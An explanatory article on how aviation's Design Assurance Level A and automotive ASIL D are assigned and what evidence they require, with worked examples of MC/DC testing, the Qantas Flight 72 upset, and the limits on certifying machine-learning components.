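# Design Assurance Level A and ASIL D: what the highest criticality levels require and why machine learning cannot currently meet them

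## What do Level A and ASIL D mean, and how is a function assigned to them?

Design Assurance Level A (DAL A or Level A) is the most demanding rating for software and electronics in aircraft, and Automotive Safety Integrity Level D (ASIL D) is the most demanding for those in cars. Each rating reflects how much harm a malfunction could do and determines how much evidence developers must produce before an aircraft or car may depend on the part. Engineers set the level early, usually before a detailed design exists, and use it to decide how strictly they must specify, review and test the part.

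Both schemes were developed around products that people design by hand from written requirements. A learned component's behaviour comes from training on data. The term covers the trained model and the processing immediately before and after it. Whether such a component could ever hold Level A or ASIL D depends first on how a function is assigned that rating, which aviation and the car industry decide quite differently.

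### How an aircraft function gets its level

The governing US rule for large passenger aircraft is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires failures with worse effects to be less likely. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one "means of compliance" with the rule, meaning a method that an authority accepts as showing that an applicant has met a requirement. For the detail, manufacturers use two documents from the standards body SAE International. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development process as a whole, and ARP4761A covers methods of safety assessment.

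Assigning a level begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, then determine what would happen if each one stopped or worked incorrectly. The FAA notes that, at the aircraft level, these effects do not depend on how the function is implemented. A function is therefore just as critical whether it uses a neural network or cables and hydraulics.

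Legal status makes no difference either. Transponders are compulsory equipment, yet their failure may have only minor effects, while an autoflight system that no rule requires can fail catastrophically. What counts is the effect, and in judging it engineers consider the phase of flight, the weather, and whether the crew would notice the problem in time and cope with it. They also have to look at combinations, because failures that are minor one at a time can be catastrophic together. Every failure condition ends up in one of five classes:

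| Failure class | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
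| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload; some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation needed | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The probabilities are the FAA's. The letters belong to ARP4754B and to DO-178C, the standard for avionics software.

### One in a billion

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, dates from the certification of Concorde and owes more to rough division than to measurement. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them. That left a budget of one accident per ten million hours for all system-related causes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than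 a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since, reasoning that aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Because the calculations are imprecise, it treats a result within a factor of three of the target as "on the order of" it. Meeting the target means that the failure condition is not expected to occur during the combined service life of all aircraft of the type. If a thousand aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, they would accumulate 90 million hours, and a failure condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 9% chance of occurring.

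A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, regardless of its probability. Designers must assume that any one element, however reliable, will fail during any one flight, and the aircraft must survive. The FAA's definition of "single failure" includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent, so the failures of two computers that share a power supply may count as a single failure.

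Together, the two demands push designers towards redundancy. A catastrophe might require two failures, one of which can stay hidden. If the hidden failure is present one time in a thousand, the other part can fail at up to 10⁻⁶ per hour and the combined rate is still 10⁻⁹ per hour, so no part has to last a billion hours. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and the FAA adds that a low calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can still happen.

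### Why software has no failure rate

That arithmetic suits random failures, which come from hardware wearing out or from physical disturbances. A batch of identical pumps will fail at scattered times, and engineers can estimate the failure rate from records. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification or design, and it recurs whenever its trigger does. Software has only systematic failures, because programs do not wear out. If a program mishandles one combination of speed and altitude, it will do so every time that combination occurs, and three computers running the same program will all get it wrong at the same time.

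For this reason DO-178C attaches no failure rate to software at any level. Level A does not mean that a program fails once in a billion hours, although people often read it that way. The FAA draws the same line in its definitions: errors may cause failures, but they are not themselves failures, and the probability figures are for "statistically controllable" contributors only. (It also declines to put numbers on mistakes by pilots, for want of a feasible method.)

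A software error shows up in service at the rate at which its trigger occurs. But nobody can look up that rate for an error that nobody has found, and once somebody finds the error, they correct it.

Engineers used to deal with design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and for simple systems they still can. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because no one can enumerate all the states, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. Engineers instead use development assurance, a set of planned activities that give confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. The worse the possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous those activities have to be. Level A is the most rigorous level, and for software it is used in place of a failure probability because nobody knows how to calculate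 one.

A component trained on data needs an equivalent, which EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls learning assurance. It consists of planned actions to establish that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, so that the component meets its requirements, stays robust and generalises well enough. A component generalises if it performs adequately on inputs that were not in the training data.

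### The names, and an example

The terminology is inconsistent for historical reasons. In 1982 the FAA sorted functions into non-essential, essential and critical. Under the next edition of that guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), major failure conditions were to be improbable and catastrophic ones extremely improbable, with no separate hazardous class. European authorities kept one, and the FAA added it to its own rule only in 2024. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, introduced the letters A to E in 1992 under the name "software level". DO-254, the standard for avionics hardware, uses "design assurance level".

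ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of the SAE guidelines, then divided assurance levels into two kinds. The function development assurance level (FDAL) applies to an aircraft function, such as controlling pitch. The item development assurance level (IDAL) applies to a piece of software or hardware that helps perform the function, and it determines which objectives developers must meet under DO-178C or DO-254, as Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction* explains. Sources differ on whether the D stands for "design" or "development". Patmos Engineering uses "design" for FDAL, as do Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer for IDAL in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, whereas EASA writes "development assurance level". The letters A to E mean the same thing in either case, but a function and an item can have different levels, so it matters which of them a given level applies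 to.

Loss of pitch control shows how a level travels from one to the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, following an example in ARP4761, starts from broad aircraft functions such as "Control Flight Path" and "Control Aircraft on the Ground", breaks the second down until it reaches the slowing of the aircraft on the runway, and arrives at the failure condition "loss of deceleration capability". Pitch goes the same way:

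1. Controlling the flight path includes controlling pitch, that is, raising and lowering the nose.
2. One failure condition is the total loss of pitch control in flight.
3. The crew could then neither hold altitude nor land. The FAA classes any failure condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless other guidance provides otherwise.
4. The function therefore gets FDAL A. The design must keep the failure condition at or below the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no single failure may bring it about.
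5. Suppose the design uses several flight-control computers that all run one program. An error in that program could disable every one of them together, so the program gets IDAL A.

Step 5 depends on the architecture. If two independent items would both have to go wrong before pitch control was lost, ARP4754B allows designers, within limits, to develop one or both of them to a lower level than the function's. Under the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the applicant proposes and justifies each FDAL and IDAL in its certification plan, and the FAA has to concur.

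### How a hazard in a car gets its ASIL

Carmakers work to ISO 26262, an industry standard for functional safety first published in 2011. *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, describes the standard as addressing malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including both systematic failures and random hardware failures.

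The name descends from the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial electronics. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* calls a SIL one-dimensional, since it involves only the probability of failure in a given mode of operation. An ASIL has three dimensions. Engineers take a malfunction, place it in a particular driving situation, and rate the result on each:

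- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E0, "incredible", to E4, high probability. It is the likelihood of being in the driving situation, and has nothing to do with how often the part fails.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. It concerns what the driver can do, leaving aside any help from the car's electronics.

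All three ratings take the malfunction as given. Once the engineers have agreed on them, the rest is a matter of looking up a grid, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces:

| Severity and controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 with C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 with C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1 with C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 with C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
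| S2 with C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 with C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 with C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3 with C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 with C3 | A | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management and means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough. An event rated zero on any of the three scales falls outside the scheme. For the rest, the level in the grid depends only on the sum of the three digits. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Of the 36 combinations, 18 are QM and only one is ASIL D, the one with the worst rating on all three scales.

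Steering is a good example because the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has published much of its analysis of a generic steer-by-wire system, in which electronics carry the driver's commands to the wheels. Its analysts listed 24 functions of the system and applied seven standard guidewords to each to generate ways it might deviate. They obtained 138 malfunctions, of which 84 led to at least one of six vehicle-level hazards. The first hazard is unintended lateral motion, in which the car moves sideways further or faster than commanded, or in the opposite direction. A sensor that reads the driver's steering effort in the wrong direction would be enough to cause it.

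On a fast road with oncoming traffic, that hazard rates S3 because the collision could kill, E4 because driving at speed is an everyday situation, and C3 because the driver has only a fraction of a second to counteract wheels that are turning by themselves. The grid gives ASIL D for this combination, and EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work?* likewise puts steering failure in a moving vehicle at that level. Engineers then write a safety goal, such as preventing unintended lateral motion, and the requirements on sensors, motors and software inherit ASIL D from it. In a car park at walking pace, the same malfunction might rate S1, E4 and C2, which is only ASIL A. The safety goal has to cover both situations, so it takes the higher rating.

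These ratings involve a good deal of judgement. Synopsys' *What is ASIL?* illustrates this with the question of whether a driver is as likely to meet black ice in Tahiti as in Canada. To make ratings more consistent, SAE publishes worked results in *J2980_201804 Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), though only for collision hazards from motion-control systems in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes.

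Controllability is the least certain of the three factors once a car drives itself. Becker and colleagues note that people find it hard to stay attentive while passively monitoring a machine, and they consider the driver's actual engagement crucial to the analysis. A hazard that an alert driver could correct may rate C1 or C2. Without an alert driver, the same hazard rates C3, which raises the ASIL by one or two levels even though the steering hardware has not changed. Automation therefore tends to push functions towards ASIL D.

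### Why A and D are not interchangeable

The two scales are lettered in opposite directions, with A the highest level in aviation and D the highest in automotive. Level D in aviation is for minor failures, so "a DAL D neural network" is a far more modest claim than "an ASIL D neural network" would be.

The two scales do not correspond level for level, even with the letters reversed. A crash that kills one person gets the top severity rating in a car. In an airliner, the death of a single passenger would ordinarily be classed as hazardous, which is Level B, because the FAA reserves "catastrophic" for two or more deaths. ISO 26262 also lowers the level when the driving situation is rare, so a fatal, uncontrollable event drops from ASIL D to ASIL A if the situation is rare enough to count as E1. Aviation makes no such reduction, and a catastrophic failure condition stays at Level A even if it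 can arise only during landing. Where a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, the FAA wants the design to meet the probability target in those phases instead of averaging the risk over the whole flight. Aviation also has no separate controllability score, because the definition of each failure class already includes the crew's ability to cope.

The two levels also carry different obligations. Level A comes with the 10⁻⁹ target and the ban on catastrophic single failures. ISO 26262 sets its own numerical targets for random hardware failures and limits the share of single faults that can violate a safety goal, without forbidding them. This is partly because many cars with a fault can brake to a halt, whereas an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches a runway. Steer-by-wire fits this explanation less well, since NHTSA observes that the system must still provide directional control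 after it detects a fault. An aviation authority must also agree to the levels, whereas carmakers and their suppliers ordinarily assign ASILs themselves. A supplier therefore cannot offer an ASIL D component as Level A based on its rating alone. It would have to show, objective by objective, that its evidence also satisfies the aviation standards.

Under its machine learning guidance, EASA will initially accept only learned components that contain no item at IDAL A or B. The FAA, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, favours starting with low-criticality uses such as advisory functions at Level D. ISO 26262, the automotive standard, has no comparable cut-off, and carmakers already use neural networks in driving functions by designing the system so that the ASIL D claim does not rest on the network alone.

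## What evidence must avionics software at Level A supply?

Developers of airborne software normally show that it meets its assigned level by following DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed together in 2011 and which European authorities cite as ED-12C. DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which are statements the developer must show to be true, for example that the source code complies with its requirements. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, DO-178C is an acceptable means of compliance, and applicants should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce all the associated records.

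DO-178C describes activities for meeting its objectives, but a developer may plan different ones if the authority agrees. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) therefore left out the activities and worked out the argument that the objectives imply. The main argument is that if the requirements given to the software team properly describe what the system needs, and each stage of development faithfully carries out the stage before, then the finished program does what the system needs. A second argument, about planning, checking and record-keeping, gives reasons to trust the first.

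### From a requirement to machine code

Ground spoilers make a convenient example. These panels rise from the top of the wing after landing to destroy its lift, and if they came up in flight the aircraft could crash. Suppose that their control software is Level A. In simplified form, the chain of evidence has six links:

1. System engineers write the system requirements and allocate some of them to software. The spoilers must deploy once the aircraft is on the runway, and never in the air.
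2. High-level requirements state what the software must do: command deployment when both main landing-gear legs are compressed, or when the wheels are spinning faster than a set speed.
3. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information, such as the names of the signals and the exact speed. Alongside them, designers draw up an architecture, which divides the program into parts and fixes how data passes between them.
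4. Programmers write the source code. Somewhere in it is the expression "(A and B) or C", where A stands for the left leg being compressed, B for the right leg being compressed and C for the wheels spinning fast enough.
5. A compiler translates the source code into executable object code, the instructions that the flight computer actually runs.
6. Testers write tests from both sets of requirements and run the object code against them. Some tests use normal inputs. Others, called robustness tests, use abnormal ones, such as a landing-gear signal that flickers.

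At each step, reviewers check that the new product complies with the one above it and is accurate and consistent. DO-178C never defines "accurate", as Holloway and Graydon point out, so the parties need to agree on a definition from elsewhere. Developers must also document traceability, which means recording the links in both directions between each requirement and its design, code and tests. Tracing down from the requirements can reveal any that nobody implemented, and tracing back up can reveal code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

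DO-178C calls a software requirement "derived" if it does not trace to a higher-level requirement, and obliges the software team to pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. For example, a designer might decide that the software should ignore any change in a landing-gear signal that lasts less than a fifth of a second, to filter out noise. The system requirements do not call for this filter, and it delays the spoilers. The software team's own objectives concern correctness, and a correct program can still be unsafe, so the safety engineers have to judge whether the delay is dangerous.

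For the supporting records, developers must label every version of every item, log each problem and control each change. They must also be able to rebuild any released program exactly, so they must keep the compiler too, because another version might generate slightly different code from the same source.

### What Level A adds

The number of objectives rises with the level, though most of the increase comes well below Level A:

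| Level | Objectives | Of which with independence | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | High-level requirements and tests against them; basic planning, configuration management and quality assurance |
| C | 62 | 5 | Low-level requirements, architecture and source code; written standards; statement coverage |
| B | 69 | 18 | Decision coverage; three checks of compatibility with the target computer; three checks of verifiability |
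| A | 71 | 30 | MC/DC; verification of object code that cannot be traced to source code |

Level E has no objectives. At Level D, the evidence links the high-level requirements directly to the object code, and no objective requires anyone to check that the source code is correct. Level C adds 36 objectives because it also covers the steps between the high-level requirements and the object code.

"With independence" means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it, or that a tool does an equivalent check. At levels C and D, only quality assurance requires this independence. Level B extends it to 13 more objectives, mostly about whether each product complies with the one above it.

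Level A extends it to another 12. Two of these are the new objectives in the table. The other ten already apply at Level B, where developers may verify their own work:

- The architecture is compatible with the high-level requirements, is consistent, and keeps separated parts of the program from interfering with one another.
- The source code complies with the architecture, and is accurate and consistent.
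- The object code is robust when tested against the low-level requirements.
- The test procedures and the test results are correct, and the tests cover all the high-level and all the low-level requirements.

A Level A developer therefore has to show very little more than a Level B developer, but must have someone else check much more of the evidence. Holloway and Graydon similarly conclude that the main argument is the same at both levels and that every difference concerns confidence in the evidence.

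Published counts of the independent objectives vary. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, three more than the table at each level. It is probably also counting DO-178C's three objectives for liaison with the certification authority, which are the same at all four levels.

DO-178C seldom explains why a given set of objectives is enough. In reconstructing the argument, Holloway and Graydon repeatedly had to write down a reason that amounted to "meeting these objectives is sufficient". They report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on the specific reasons, and even less on why an objective belonged at one level and not another. This makes substitution awkward. An applicant who wants to offer a different kind of evidence has to show that it serves the same purpose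 as the old kind, and often nobody has written the purpose down. (Whether such evidence can support any estimate of how often software fails is a separate dispute.)

### MC/DC on a three-condition decision

Levels C, B and A require progressively stricter structural coverage, which measures how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that every statement has run at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, meaning that every decision has evaluated to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

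A condition is a single true-or-false item, such as "the left leg is compressed". A decision is the whole expression that combines conditions, here "(A and B) or C". MC/DC includes everything in decision coverage and also requires tests to make each condition both true and false and to show that each one affects the decision by itself. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, explain that the criterion met a need for extensive testing of complex logical expressions in safety-critical software.

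Three conditions give eight possible combinations:

| Test | A (left leg compressed) | B (right leg compressed) | C (wheels spinning) | Deploy spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 3 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 4 | True | False | False | No |
| 5 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 6 | False | True | False | No |
| 7 | False | False | True | Yes |
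| 8 | False | False | False | No |

To show the effect of a condition, a tester needs two tests in which that condition changes, the others stay fixed, and the outcome changes too:

- For A, only tests 2 and 6 will do. The left leg makes a difference only if the right leg is compressed and the wheels are not spinning.
- For B, by the same reasoning, only tests 2 and 4 will do.
- For C, there are three possible pairs: 3 and 4, 5 and 6, or 7 and 8. Tests 1 and 2 are no use, because with both legs compressed the spoilers deploy whatever the wheels are doing.

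Tests 2, 4 and 6 are therefore required. Adding test 3, which pairs with test 4, or test 5, which pairs with test 6, shows the effect of C and gives full MC/DC with four tests. Tests 7 and 8 would also show the effect of C but would bring the total to five.

The weaker criteria require much less. If the program does nothing except set the deploy command when the decision is true, test 1 alone achieves statement coverage. Tests 7 and 8 achieve decision coverage, although the landing-gear leg inputs are the same in both. A program that used only the wheel inputs would therefore pass both tests.

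A tester could run all eight combinations of three conditions, and LDRA, another tool vendor, considers exhaustive testing practical for up to three conditions. A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, whereas MC/DC needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. With ten conditions, exhaustive testing takes 1,024 tests and MC/DC takes at least 11. NASA's software handbook also uses MC/DC where running every combination is impractical.

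Reliable figures on the cost of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) are scarce. In a survey reported in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many aviation software developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Their answers are evidence of what developers believed, and Hayhurst and Veerhusen attribute part of the difficulty to how little had been published on MC/DC. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), a NASA guide by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, gives certification authorities a five-step method for checking a developer's MC/DC claims without a coverage tool.

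### What coverage is for

The table makes it look as if testers should choose their tests to achieve MC/DC. DO-178C has them work in the opposite order. They write tests from the requirements, without reference to the structure of the code, and run them while a tool records which parts of the code those tests exercise. Any part left over needs an explanation, and there are four usual ones:

- The testers missed something that the requirements call for, so they need to add a test.
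- The code does something useful that no requirement mentions, so the requirements need correcting.
- The code serves no purpose, perhaps because it survives from an earlier version, and the developers should remove it.
- The code is there deliberately but is switched off in this aircraft, as with an option that another airline ordered. The developers then have to show that nothing can activate it by accident.

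Coverage analysis thus checks both the tests and the requirements. It also helps find unintended functions, which matter a great deal at Level A because nobody has assessed what they might do.

Code can achieve high coverage and still be wrong. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)". Tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 still give the right answer, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty expression. Yet the spoilers will stay down whenever the left leg is not compressed, however fast the wheels are spinning. Somebody who picked tests only to satisfy the coverage tool could miss this mistake, but a tester working from the requirement would notice that wheel speed alone is supposed to be enough to raise the spoilers, and would find the mistake by trying test 7.

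Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If a programmer forgets a requirement completely, the omission leaves no unexercised code, so only traceability or a requirements-based test would expose it. An assessor learns almost nothing from a neural network's coverage because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test can produce 100% coverage.

### Compilers, tools, proofs and special-purpose chips

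The other objective unique to Level A concerns the compiler. Developers usually measure coverage on the source code, but the aircraft runs object code, and the two do not always correspond. A compiler may add instructions, such as a check that the program is not reading past the end of a list and a routine to handle the error if it is. No requirement covers that routine, so requirements-based tests may never run it. Level A therefore requires developers to identify any object code that cannot be traced directly to source code and verify that it is correct. One way is to compile samples of each kind of source statement the project uses, with the same compiler settings, and examine the resulting object code. Vendors such as TASKING sell support for this work as source-to-object-code verification (*DO-178C Certification*).

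Developers do not normally have to prove that the compiler is trustworthy, because they test its output. When they rely on a tool instead of doing a required check themselves, they have to qualify it under DO-330, a companion document that defines five tool qualification levels. The most demanding, TQL-1, applies to a tool that could insert an error into Level A software, such as a code generator whose output nobody reviews. A coverage analyser, which could at worst fail to detect an error, needs only TQL-5.

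Another companion, DO-333, allows formal methods (mathematical analysis of a precise description of the software) to replace some reviews and tests. A proof can show that the program behaves correctly for all inputs, while a test shows this for only one set. Researchers at the University of York and the company QinetiQ had earlier examined whether proof could be at least as convincing as the testing it replaced, and the group that wrote DO-333 considered their results. Developers who use formal methods must still run tests on the target computer, because a proof about the code does not establish that the hardware runs it as the model assumes. They must also show by other means what coverage analysis would have shown, including that the software contains no unintended code.

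Much of the logic in a modern aircraft is built into chips, which DO-178C does not cover. The industry instead uses DO-254, which RTCA issued in 2000 with five levels corresponding to those for software. It matters most for devices too complex to test exhaustively. As with software, Level A developers must trace requirements through to the finished device and have others verify their work. They must also carry out additional analysis. One accepted form measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the elements of the design, much as structural coverage does for code.

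### Requirements that are wrong

The evidence described so far assumes that the system requirements are correct. Suppose the aircraft touches down on its left leg on a flooded runway, and the tyres skim over the water without spinning up. Test 4 covers this case, and the spoilers stay down. The pilots need them to deploy, but the fault is in the requirement, so the code meets the requirement, the tests pass and coverage is complete.

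DO-178C deals mainly with verification, which establishes that a product meets its requirements, rather than validation, which establishes that the requirements are correct and complete. According to Holloway and Graydon, specialists in airborne software understand well that the quality of the system requirements is determined elsewhere, and that a team following DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements. Even for the high-level and low-level requirements that the software team writes itself, no objective directly requires proof that the set is complete.

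The Qantas Flight 72 accident on 7 October 2008 shows how such a gap can remain after a rigorous process. The Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth, cruising at 37,000 feet, when its flight-control computers twice pushed the nose down. The first command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011).

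The computers had received false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Three separate units supplied this reading, and the software had a procedure for dealing with a faulty one:

1. In normal operation it used the average of units 1 and 2, after comparing all three for consistency.
2. If unit 1 or unit 2 suddenly deviated from the others, the software disregarded the new readings and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
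3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, it accepted the next readings as valid.

This procedure handled a single spike, a steady drift and nearly every pattern of repeated spikes. On this flight, however, unit 1 sent one spike that started the 1.2-second period and another that was present when it ended. The software accepted the second reading, 50.6 degrees, and averaged it with the healthy unit's reading to get 26 degrees. At that angle the aircraft would have been close to stalling, so the software commanded the nose down, as its designers had intended for a real stall.

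According to the ATSB, Airbus developed the software to Level 1 of DO-178A, the top level of the edition then in force, and developed later revisions to Level A. Engineers wrote the functional requirements in a formal graphical language, which allowed tools to generate much of the code automatically and left little room for translation errors. The flaw arose before the coding stage, when Airbus redesigned the procedure because the original had wrongly rejected a good sensor during a test flight in December 1991. The redesign introduced the 1.2-second period. Airbus put the new version through safety assessment, simulation and testing, but none of these revealed the problem. The safety assessment for the flight-control system filled more than 2,000 pages and identified the danger of a false reading pushing the nose down, but the only cause it found was two units failing together.

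ATSB reports wide agreement among specialists that when software contributes to an accident, the fault usually lies in the requirements rather than the code. The investigators were nevertheless wary of blaming Flight 72 on incomplete requirements. A general requirement to withstand any failure of a single unit would not necessarily have helped, because Airbus believed the design already did so. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would have been more useful, but realistically nobody would have written one before seeing the problem. ATSB preferred to treat the case as a failure of safety assessment and the other checks on the design. It thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically trying every type of input in each mode of the procedure, especially at the transitions between modes.

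The aircraft still met the numerical standard. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous because loss of the aircraft was very unlikely. This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which was within the range the certification guidance allowed for hazardous failures.

Software in another Airbus flight-control computer led to a much larger intervention in November 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark had pitched down without a command from the pilots. It lost about 100 feet, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. Airbus traced a possible cause to L104, a recent software standard for the elevator aileron computer, which helps control pitch and roll. On 28 November it told airlines to return to the previous standard, L103+. The recall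 affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to *Single Event Upset* by the Belgian solar-research centre SIDC, and EASA required the change before the next passenger flight.

The suspected trigger is a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The ATSB had considered the same explanation for the false readings on Flight 72 but did not have enough evidence to decide. A particle strike is a hardware event, but software can limit the damage. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), by Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, gives an example from his work on the Airbus A380's landing-gear software. His team kept three copies of all critical data so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. DO-248C, which explains DO-178C but adds no objectives to it, lists this and many other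 defences.

Official findings support only part of the comparison with Flight 72. EASA states that a software update introduced the susceptibility. Its current order, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and warns that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The US National Transportation Safety Board recorded in its preliminary report of January 2026 that Airbus had identified a concern with the software's design. Neither body has publicly explained how the weakness got through development. Daniels suspects that the update added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked protections such as triple copies, but he calls this a guess. If he is right, the next question is whether anyone had written a requirement for those protections, because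 without one the developers could have met every objective for code and tests and still delivered the weakness.

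## What evidence must a car's system supply at ASIL D?

Aviation divides assurance among DO-178C, ARP4754B and other documents, while ISO 26262 covers the whole process in one standard, from hazard analysis through system design, hardware and software to tests of the complete vehicle. The current edition, from 2018, has twelve parts and applies to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds.

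### From a safety goal to a controller

ISO (2018) describes the life cycle in Part 2 of the standard, which deals with management. For the steer-by-wire system and its safety goal of preventing unintended lateral motion, the work would run roughly as follows (the design details are only illustrative):

1. Engineers define the "item", meaning the system under analysis. They describe its functions, boundary and interfaces, and what they assume about the rest of the car.
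2. They rate the hazards and write the safety goals, in this case at ASIL D.
3. They derive functional safety requirements, which state what the system must do about a malfunction but leave the technology open. One might be that the system must detect a steering command that doesn't match the driver's input, and must still be able to steer afterwards.
4. Technical safety requirements turn this into a design. Two sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel, a controller compares them every few milliseconds, and a second controller takes over if the first one fails.
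5. Engineers allocate these requirements to hardware and software, and specify the interface between the two. The hardware might have to give each sensor its own power supply, while the software has to make the comparison and react in time.
6. Testers check the hardware and software separately, then together, then as part of the whole system. Finally, engineers validate the safety goals on the vehicle.

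Every requirement in this chain stays at ASIL D unless the engineers split it between independent elements, which ISO 26262 calls decomposition.

Engineers must also validate the assumptions behind the rating. If they gave a hazard a lower ASIL because drivers could correct it, they have to confirm that drivers can. They also may not count the same protection twice. A team that lowers an ASIL because the car has a separate stability control system cannot list stability control again as a measure that reduces the remaining risk.

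ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, which covers software, requires engineers who write software safety requirements to consider every operating mode, and every transition between modes, that affects the software. A similar transition was involved in Qantas Flight 72, when an A330's software failed to block a false reading as it changed modes. But those modes belonged to a single algorithm, whereas Part 6 refers to modes of the vehicle, the system or the hardware. A carmaker could therefore satisfy the requirement and still miss a similar mistake.

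### Recommended and highly recommended

Many of the software requirements are the same at every ASIL. Most of the differences are in tables that grade each method for each level. In these tables, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against.

The numbering of a table's entries determines how much choice developers have. If the entries are numbered 1, 2, 3, every method with a "+" or "++" for the relevant ASIL applies, though developers may substitute an unlisted method if they explain why it satisfies the requirement. Entries numbered 1a, 1b, 1c are alternatives, from which developers choose a suitable combination. They should prefer the methods with the higher grade and must justify their selection. A single method can be enough if the justification is good.

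These are some of the grades for designing and verifying software units, the smallest pieces of a program that testers can test separately:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive programming, such as checking for zero before dividing | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Semi-formal notation for the design | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification (mathematical proof) | o | o | + | + |
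| Fault injection | + | + | + | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |

A semi-formal notation, such as a state diagram, has a fully defined syntax, although the meaning of its symbols may be less precise. A designer using a state diagram has to draw every mode and every transition between modes, whereas a description in English can leave some out.

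In fault injection, testers deliberately corrupt something and watch how the software reacts. They might overwrite a stored steering angle while the program is running to see whether the comparison with the other sensor catches the error. Requirements-based tests with valid inputs would seldom run the code that handles it.

Statement coverage drops from "++" to "+" at ASIL C, presumably because branch coverage makes it redundant. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary in Part 1, notes that tests that take every branch also execute every statement. MC/DC is the same criterion as in avionics, so the four tests that achieved it for the ground spoilers would achieve it for an identical expression in a car.

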